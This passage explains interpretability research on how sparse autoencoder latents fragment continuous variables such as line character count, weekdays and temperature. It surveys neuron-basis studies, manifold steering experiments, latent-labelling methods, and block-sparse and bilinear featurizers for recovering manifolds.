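Count latents resemble place cells in their pattern of activity, but a place cell is also a physical part of the animal, with its own firing threshold and its own connections to later cells. When its input stays below the threshold, later cells receive no signal from it, so the edge of its region affects the rest of the brain. A count latent's activity is a number in the researcher's autoencoder, and Haiku does the same calculations whether or not anyone has trained that autoencoder.

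A physical part does not automatically have its own content either. The same place cell can fire in one corner of one enclosure, in the middle of another, and nowhere in a third, so a later cell that received only its signal would not have enough information to determine the animal's position. Neuroscientists therefore often say that the population of cells represents position, and Bhalla and colleagues apply the same idea to latents. The cell's physical threshold allows a consumer to use it as a distinct item, but does not establish that any consumer does.

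Some neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, are curve detectors, which respond to curved edges within a limited range of orientations. Orientation is a continuous, cyclic variable, so each of these neurons covers part of a circle. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and tested the latents on artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps where no curve-detecting neuron responded.

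Gorton interprets these latents as curve detectors that the network had spread over several neurons. We would also expect them if the network represented orientation as one circle and the autoencoder tiled that circle regardless of which stretches had their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues note that the curve-detecting latents show ripples like those in Haiku's count curve, which fits the second interpretation. To support the first, we would need to show that later layers use the combinations of neurons that the new latents pick out.

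A different neuron in InceptionV1 responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the latent for both orientations became weaker and the other two became stronger. The neuron had not changed, and later layers still received a single number from it. That number does not distinguish the two curves unless it is combined with the output of other neurons. The latents therefore describe the image more neatly than the neuron does, but they describe less accurately what this part of the network passes on.

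### The return to neurons

In each layer of a language model, after the attention heads, the activation passes through a bank of neurons called an MLP. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by the neuron's activity. A latent has the same form, with its activity multiplying its decoder direction. If researchers could understand neurons directly, they would have units whose boundaries are set by the network rather than by the autoencoder.

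Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because neurons had seemed to mix unrelated subjects, and several works from 2026 challenge that impression. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations using neurons can be as sparse as those using latents, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3 32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

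In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output. They report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B was active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron makes the same contribution to both answers, adding the name "John" for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

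*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard close to the consumer-based theories. It describes a neuron by the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output, and treats the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. In a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 models. The share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. A complete explanation in terms of neurons would therefore still become much longer as models grow.

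These findings mainly concern separate subjects, such as names, facts and kinds of object, so they do not establish how neurons divide a continuous scale. The closest result is Cammarata's, on vision models, where a small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car and a larger one may have several neurons for specific kinds. This resembles feature splitting, except that the network's own training does the splitting, so each neuron has a real threshold and real connections. But kinds of car are also separate items, so the result does not show that a larger language model would give each stretch of a temperature scale its own neuron.

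Interpretable neurons don't rule out manifolds either. Tigges and colleagues mention manifolds as units that researchers might need if single neurons had no identifiable roles. But a network can have both, because a neuron with a clear role may take its input from a curve. For instance, one neuron in Llama responds to starting hours that are multiples of five. There is a real boundary between those hours and the others, but the neuron's existence doesn't justify dividing the clock into neighbouring arcs.

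### Steering along the curve

If later layers use an activation's position on a curve, moving the activation along the curve should change the model's behaviour in an orderly way, and moving it off the curve should disrupt that behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests this in Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks whose answers are days, months, letters or ages. One question, for example, asks for the age of someone five years older than a seven-year-old. The team averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the output probabilities at each step.

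According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, following the curve moved the probability through the weekday answers in order, from Monday through Thursday. Following the straight line often made the probability jump between answers that are not neighbours, and even led the model to predict words that are not days.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the team fitted a second curve, through the average output probabilities for each answer in ordinary use. They compared an output p with a point q on this curve using the Bhattacharyya distance,

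d(p, q) = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

This distance is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the sets overlap less. For each path, they averaged the distance from each output to the nearest point on the curve.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

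They also worked backwards from a sequence of natural outputs, using an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The optimiser did not use the shape of the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path followed that curve fairly well, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the path's R² was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line. The search was restricted to 32 of the dimensions used to fit the activation curve, which made a close match more likely.

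These results support the claim that later layers read position, but Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, so few components remain after layer 28 to read it. Activations this close to the output may resemble the output probabilities in shape mainly because the model is about to convert them into those probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Haiku are better evidence in this respect, because they changed the count in early layers and the effect had to pass through the rest of the network.

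Another experiment used a network that predicts the next video frame of a car driving in a valley. When the team moved the network's activation along the curve for the car's position, the car in the predicted frames travelled smoothly up the hill. When they moved the activation in a straight line instead, the car blurred and then appeared at its destination. The car's position is continuous, so an intervention that leaves the curve can also cause jumps like those that Miao and colleagues took as a sign of discrete positions in their 3D model.

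None of these experiments steered with a single latent. The straight path joins two averages, whereas steering with a latent usually means adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the existing activation. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this pushes the activation off the manifold, and offer this as an explanation for why steering with single latents often works poorly. They don't measure the effect, but a simple circle illustrates what to expect.

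Put the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, so that Thursday is 154 degrees from Monday. Halfway along the straight line between them, the activation's length is only 0.22. If length encodes intensity, hardly any day is present at that point, which would explain why unrelated words can take over. Now start at Monday and add a multiple of the direction for Thursday:

| Amount added | Angle from Monday | Length |
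|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 1 | 77° | 0.45 |
| 2 | 133° | 1.18 |
| 3 | 143° | 2.14 |

Adding Thursday's direction to an activation that represents Monday makes the activation first too short and then too long, and it never quite reaches Thursday. To reach Thursday at normal length, we have to remove Monday while adding Thursday. Moving along the curve therefore means raising the activity of some latents while lowering that of others, as happens when the value changes in ordinary text. A latent's direction can specify where the activation should end up, but the change needed to get there depends on where the activation starts.

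Poor steering with a single latent would not show that the latent lacks content of its own. Adding a Thursday feature without removing the Monday feature might disrupt the model's output even if the two features were entirely separate.

### An experiment on borders

A better experiment would test whether later parts of a network change their response at the latents' borders. Llama 3.1 8B would be suitable because it is an open model with a known curve for character count. Researchers would train many autoencoders on the same layer, with different sizes, designs and random seeds. They would also train some only on text with short lines and others only on text with long lines. The network stays the same, so if the borders move between autoencoders, they would imply different places where its response should change.

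The researchers would then move an activation along the count curve in small steps, keeping the rest of it constant. The steps should be equally long on the curve, because one extra character may move the activation less at high counts. After each step, they would record the outputs of all later neurons and attention heads and the probability of a line break. The sensitivity at each position is the change in each output divided by the step length. They could compare the sensitivity at each dictionary's borders with a baseline, the sensitivity at the same borders shifted by random amounts.

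Line width and the next word also have to vary, because they change the threshold for whether a word fits but should not move a count latent's border. The method also needs a positive control. One could train a copy of the model on text with a single line width, where a neuron that switches at a fixed count just before the margin would be useful, and check that the test detects such a neuron.

If single latents have their own content, some consumers should be unusually sensitive at fixed counts, and the borders of different dictionaries should cluster at those counts. If only the whole curve has content, sensitivity should be smooth or have peaks that move with the margin, and the latents' real borders should do no better than the shifted ones. Someone who accepts both descriptions would have to say in advance which tasks make a range useful. The copy trained on a single width would be a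 natural candidate for such a task.

Neurons and latents might both have borders at the same counts because those counts are common in text, even if no neuron uses the latent's range. The dictionaries trained on short and long lines would help test this, since their borders should follow their training text while the network's neurons stay the same. To show that the network uses the range, the researchers would still have to move the activation across the border, block the response of the neuron that switches there, and find that the model's line breaks change. Some latents might pass this test while others on the same curve fail, and then only some stretches of the curve would have content of their own.

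## What happens to one label per latent

Researchers usually label a latent long before anyone could test it this way. The label is a short phrase, such as "Cold weather and its effects", which suggests the latent has one meaning of its own. Such phrases suit many latents, but they lead to predictable mistakes for latents that cover a curve.

### How latents get their labels

In the simplest labelling method, a person reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a phrase describing what they have in common. This is impractical for a whole dictionary. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on failures of automated labelling, gives 16,384 to 262,144 latents as the typical size. At one minute per latent, a dictionary of the larger size would take one person about two years of full-time work. Language models therefore write most labels, using a technique that researchers first applied to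 single neurons.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a current method for labeling latents. For each latent, a language model receives up to ten excerpts on which the latent is most active, plus five from each quarter of its active tokens when ranked by activation strength. Each excerpt ends at the token where activation is measured and includes up to 32 tokens before it. The model writes one sentence about what activates the latent. A second model reads only this sentence and new excerpts, and predicts whether the latent is active on each. The label's score is the probability that the second model ranks an active excerpt above an inactive one.

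The score depends heavily on the choice of inactive excerpts. Most random text has nothing to do with weather, so the label "weather" would score almost as well on it as "cold weather". The paper adds a harder test that uses excerpts where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. When latents cover a curve, the other latent will often be a neighbour, so a label can score well only if it separates cold days from cool ones.

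### Right for a stretch, silent about the variable

Goodfire accepts that the labels for the cold-weather and extreme-heat latents, which lie at opposite ends of the temperature curve in Llama 3.1 8B, may each be accurate locally. But neither label indicates that both latents belong to one scale, or that other latents lie between them. A latent near the middle might get a label about picnics or pleasant afternoons if its texts describe those, and that label would give a reader no reason to connect it with cold weather.

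The procedure makes this likely because the explaining model is given the texts for one latent at a time. The texts for the first latent all involve cold, so they don't show the model that temperature varies. Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting latents one at a time can also suggest a meaning that is not there.

Latents for character count are harder to label, because the tokens that activate them share only their place in the line. Before Gurnee and colleagues measured when each latent was active, they saw dozens that seemed "vaguely about newlines" and could not tell them apart by reading examples. The differences became clear only on synthetic text whose line width they controlled. They suspect that AI agents able to run such tests would write better labels.

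Excerpts of 33 tokens would make the task harder still. At about four characters per token, they cover roughly 130 characters, so they would leave out the start of the line at the highest character counts. A quality filter might also discard these latents. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) prompts a language model to reject any latent whose most active tokens have unrelated meanings or functions, even when their contexts look similar. A latent that is active on "called" in one text and "the" in another, both 42 characters into a line, would probably be rejected.

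### Three mistakes with the count latents

Given a list of labels, people may count each one as a separate concept. Haiku's ten count latents would then be ten concepts, each treated the same as a latent for Albert Einstein, although together they describe one variable. The latents that share a range of about 20 to 45 characters but respond differently to line width would add to the total. In the simulation by Michaud and colleagues, where nearly all of 100 million latents went to a single manifold, counting latents would overstate the number of features by a factor of about 33.

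People can also wrongly conclude that a concept is absent because the latent labelled with it is inactive. A team at Anthropic distinguishes specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active, from sensitivity, the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present. The usual labelling method starts from active examples, so it mostly checks specificity.

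To estimate sensitivity, the team asked Claude to rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 short passages, then checked how often the latent was active on the relevant ones. The latents did not fully match the loose concepts researchers had associated with them. The team found some evidence that several latents jointly cover a broad topic, but could not say whether this explained all the gaps.

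Suppose that tokens are spread evenly over character counts from 1 to 150, and that someone labels the latent that is active from 35 to 55 "position in the line". The label has perfect specificity, because every token that activates the latent has a position in a line. Its sensitivity is only 14%, because the latent is inactive on the other 129 counts. A researcher who found this latent inactive at 70 characters might conclude that Haiku no longer represented the position, even though other latents did represent it.

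Adding the range to the label fixes this, but people may then treat the range as a category. They might call 35 to 55 characters "the middle of the line", but 45 characters is near the end of a 50-character line and less than a third of the way along a 150-character line. Even the exact range can mislead, because it groups 54 with 36 and leaves out 56, although 54 is much closer to 56 than to 36 on Haiku's curve.

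### The complexity tax

Ten accurate labels can still make a model look more complicated than it is, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. If the line widths also take ten latents, fully describing how one boundary head compares count with width would take a table of 100 numbers, and describing three such heads would take 300. But in terms of the two curves, each head performs a rotation with its own offset.

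Gurnee and colleagues do not conclude that the latents were a mistake. They had first tried to study line breaking without them, by training probes and replacing activations, and this "turned out poorly". They did not know to separate the character count from the line width, and did not expect to find the width only at line breaks. Some of their probes targeted a mixture of quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, and they began with probes for a single direction, which could not have revealed a curve.

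The team made progress with an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influence which others on a given prompt. It contained latents for the count, the width and the approaching margin. Several count latents were often active at once with different strengths, which suggested that they were pieces of a continuous curve. The team used the latents to decide what to measure, then used the curve to explain the results more simply. After finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted from the geometry that there had to be others.

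This worked because a program can compute the character count for any token. When no such quantity is known, Gurnee and colleagues regard a fragmented but true description as a considerable achievement, and call for methods that find simpler structure automatically.

### What the list leaves out

Another objection to lists of labels is that they leave out how the latents are arranged in activation space. A researcher with a perfect dictionary, one with exact reconstructions and a precise label for every latent, could give a colleague the labels and each latent's activity on every text. The colleague could then build a new activation space by assigning each latent a random direction nearly perpendicular to the rest. If the labels and activities were a complete explanation, the network should work as well with the new space as with the old one.

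Without the original decoder directions, the weekdays would no longer lie in order around a circle, and the boundary heads in Haiku could not rotate the count curve onto the width curve, because their matrices fit the original arrangement. The researcher could send these directions along with the labels, but a large table of numbers would explain no more than the network's own weights.

The similarities between all pairs of decoder directions already contain the arrangement, since they fix the directions up to a rotation of the whole space. But a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, too many for a person to read. The statement that ten latents lie in order along one curve conveys much of what matters about those ten, though it omits their spacing. In GPT-2, for example, recent years are further apart.

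### Grouping latents by when they are active

Such sentences require knowing which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues look for groups with an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. They reduce each latent to a state s, which is +1 when the latent is active and −1 when it is not, and model the probability of a whole pattern of states as

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

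The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct connection between latents i and j after accounting for all the others. If the coupling is −0.5, the odds that one latent is active fall to about a seventh of their previous value when the other switches on.

The signs of the couplings between latents indicate how the dictionary covers a manifold. If a small fixed group of latents captures the manifold, they are active together and their couplings are mostly positive. If narrow latents shatter it, when one is active the others tend not to be, and the couplings are strongly negative. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The method therefore ignores the signs and uses a standard algorithm to group latents with strong couplings. It keeps a group if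 a few principal components account for most of its activity, since this suggests a low-dimensional shape.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents, using the three most relevant latents for each of colours, weekdays and temperature. A good measure should give high values within each trio and low values between trios. Ising couplings and the conditional probability of being active together separated the trios most clearly. The cosine similarity of decoder directions and the correlation between activity levels failed. Pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents are active together with how often that would happen by chance, was not among the best.

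The test covered only nine latents, and an earlier result conflicts with it. Engels and colleagues found their circles of weekdays by clustering decoder directions, and got no interesting clusters from a measure of joint activity. The best measure may depend on how finely the dictionary divides the manifold, because neighbouring latents in a fine tiling have similar directions, while a few latents that span a subspace can be almost perpendicular.

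When Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a group nobody had been looking for, about measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. They still call the method "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that take part in several manifolds blur the groups. The fact that latents are rarely active together is also weak evidence, on its own, that they cover a curve. Latents for French and German text might rarely be active together, even though there is no continuous scale between the two languages.

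### Blocks in place of single directions

Grouping repairs a dictionary after training. A block-sparse featurizer instead learns groups, called blocks, from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, describe three versions, which all reconstruct an activation as

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

Each D is now a set of b directions, and each z is a list of b coordinates, which may be negative. With b = 1, this is close to an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Two versions keep only the k blocks whose coordinates have the largest norm, and the third penalizes the sum of the norms. A block therefore switches on or off as a whole, and its coordinates can vary freely while it is on.

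Penalizing the length of a block's activation vector removes one reason for splitting. On a circle of radius 1, adding latents to an ordinary sparse autoencoder brings its total activity closer to 1. A single block with two perpendicular directions already reconstructs every point exactly with an activation vector of length 1, so dividing the circle further would improve neither the reconstruction nor the penalty.

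A block also gives two measurements, while a latent gives one. The block's length measures how strongly the concept is present, and its coordinates give the position on the manifold. A block for character count would stay active along the whole line, so its inactivity would be better evidence than a single latent's that the count was absent. The individual axes of a block have no special meaning, because rotating them changes neither the length nor the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues use principal component analysis to choose new axes for plotting a block.

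Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that, on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape. An ordinary autoencoder recovered about 53%, even when allowed as many of its best-fitting latents as a block has directions.

For the vision model DINOv3, whose true features are unknown, the team compared how many bits blocks and single directions need to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label stands for several directions. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while naming 30 active directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. Blocks that were allowed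 16 dimensions used about three on average.

For the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the method also produced one block that was active for curves of every orientation, while each neuron or latent covered only part of the range. Three periodic patterns, which repeat every full turn, half turn and third of a turn, accounted for 89% of the block's variance. The half-turn pattern may explain why some of the network's neurons respond equally to curves 180 degrees apart. These results support the view that Gorton's extra latents were pieces of one circle. Fel and colleagues conclude that the number of latents is an artefact of the method and not a property of the network.

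*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) confirms that blocks can recover a manifold as a single feature, but finds that features still split across blocks, even when the data contain no correlations. It also finds that mixing blocks of different sizes fails, because features settle into blocks of the wrong size early in training. Researchers must then choose one block size for all features. Three-dimensional blocks would suit the average concept in DINOv3, but not Haiku's count curve, which needs about six dimensions.

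Fel and colleagues expect blocks to fit language and video less well than images, because features in language and video may have other structure, such as a hierarchy or an order in time. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives an encouraging result from robotics. It describes a helix that many ordinary latents tile, and reports that blocks recover features for a task's state and progress.

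### Latents that measure squares

A bilinear autoencoder keeps single latents but changes what each can detect. In the version by Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, a latent multiplies two linear readings of the activation:

f(x) = (l · x)(r · x)

The autoencoder reconstructs all products of pairs of numbers in x, instead of x itself. In the simplest case l and r are the same vector w, and the latent computes (w · x)². Now take two perpendicular vectors of length one and add their squares. On a circle of radius 1 in their plane, the result is

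(w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)² = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1

This composite latent is equally active at every point on the circle, so it detects the circle as a whole. Projecting the activation onto w₁ and w₂ gives the position on the circle.

Dooms and Gauderis find candidate composites from the autoencoder's weights alone. They look for latents that interact strongly during reconstruction, combine the ten strongest in each group, and calculate the three directions that matter most to the combination. They plot activations along these directions to see the shape. In a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, one plot showed the first digits of years in an off-centre circle. They inspected about 50 candidates by eye. Most concepts looked mainly linear, but roughly half of the plots also showed some nonlinear structure.

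In the follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), the autoencoder learns the composites during training. The composites reconstructed activations better than single squares did, and five dimensions were enough to describe most of them. Letting latents combine any number of squares lowered the reconstruction error further, but these latents spread over so many dimensions that they were no easier to interpret.

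Composites do not make labels stable either. Matched latents from autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty had a similarity of 15% to 50%, while the structure they jointly described agreed above 90% when the penalties were close. Dooms and colleagues also leave testing whether changing a composite affects the model's behaviour to future work. Until that is tested, the plots are evidence about the shape of the activations, not about what later layers use.

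### Manifolds without a name

None of these methods names the variable. Fel and colleagues could identify blocks for light and shadow because they rendered scenes with known sun positions and searched for blocks that varied with the sun's position. In an image generator, they found a block for pretzels. Moving through it changes how the pretzel is twisted or braided, and nearby points give similar pretzels, but the axes of the map have no simple meaning. Llama's manifold for scientific uncertainty is an intermediate case, since people can recognise the subject from examples but have no agreed scale for it.

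When the variable is unknown, researchers can't plot a latent's activity against it, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count. They can still record which latents are neighbours and show a text from each stretch of the manifold, in order. This is more informative than a separate phrase for each latent, and it avoids inventing a name for a scale that nobody understands.

### A fuller entry

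Where the variable is known, an entry in a dictionary could look like this one for a count latent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variable | Characters since the last line break |
| Range | About 35 to 55; activity rises and then falls |
| Neighbours | The next latent covers about 45 to 65; eight more cover other counts |
| Dictionary | Crosscoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10 million latents; dictionaries of other sizes have similar ranges |

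The dictionary belongs in the entry because a latent's range may hold only in that dictionary. If the division of a curve into ranges changes with dictionary size or random seed, readers would see from the last row that they shouldn't rely on the borders between ranges.

A similar entry for the cold-weather latent would need a range in degrees. Bhalla and colleagues studied the temperature curve with the sentence "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", filling in 150 values. Recording the latent's activity for each value would give its range on such sentences. The entry should also name the test, because the latent might behave differently in a story about frostbite that gives no temperature. Haiku has a count latent that is active mainly on wide lines, and a test at a single width could miss that dependence on width.

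These entries take more work to write than a phrase, because someone has to guess the variable, write texts that vary it while holding other things constant, and find the neighbouring latents. An AI agent could do much of this, and would need to do it only for latents that appear to belong to a group.

### Where one label is enough

Many latents have no place on a scale. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, isn't a point in an ordered sequence of landmarks, so its label doesn't need a range. A short phrase is easy to write, search, and test on new text. Extra fields would add clutter, and a forced variable such as "degree of bridgeness" would be worse than none. A particular phrase can still be too broad or miss cases, so its sensitivity should be checked, but such faults don't count against the practice of giving these latents a label.

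Separate kinds may also be more common than manifolds in language models. Engels and colleagues found few clear shapes besides the calendar ones, and most of the concepts that Dooms and Gauderis inspected were mainly linear. Both searches could have missed manifolds, but neither result suggests that every latent in a language model is a fragment of one.

Weekdays are an intermediate case. "Tuesday" is a good label for a latent that is active only for Tuesday, and listing Monday and Wednesday as its neighbours adds the order of the days. For other latents, a single phrase is a reasonable default until a test shows that several of them become active in turn as one quantity changes.
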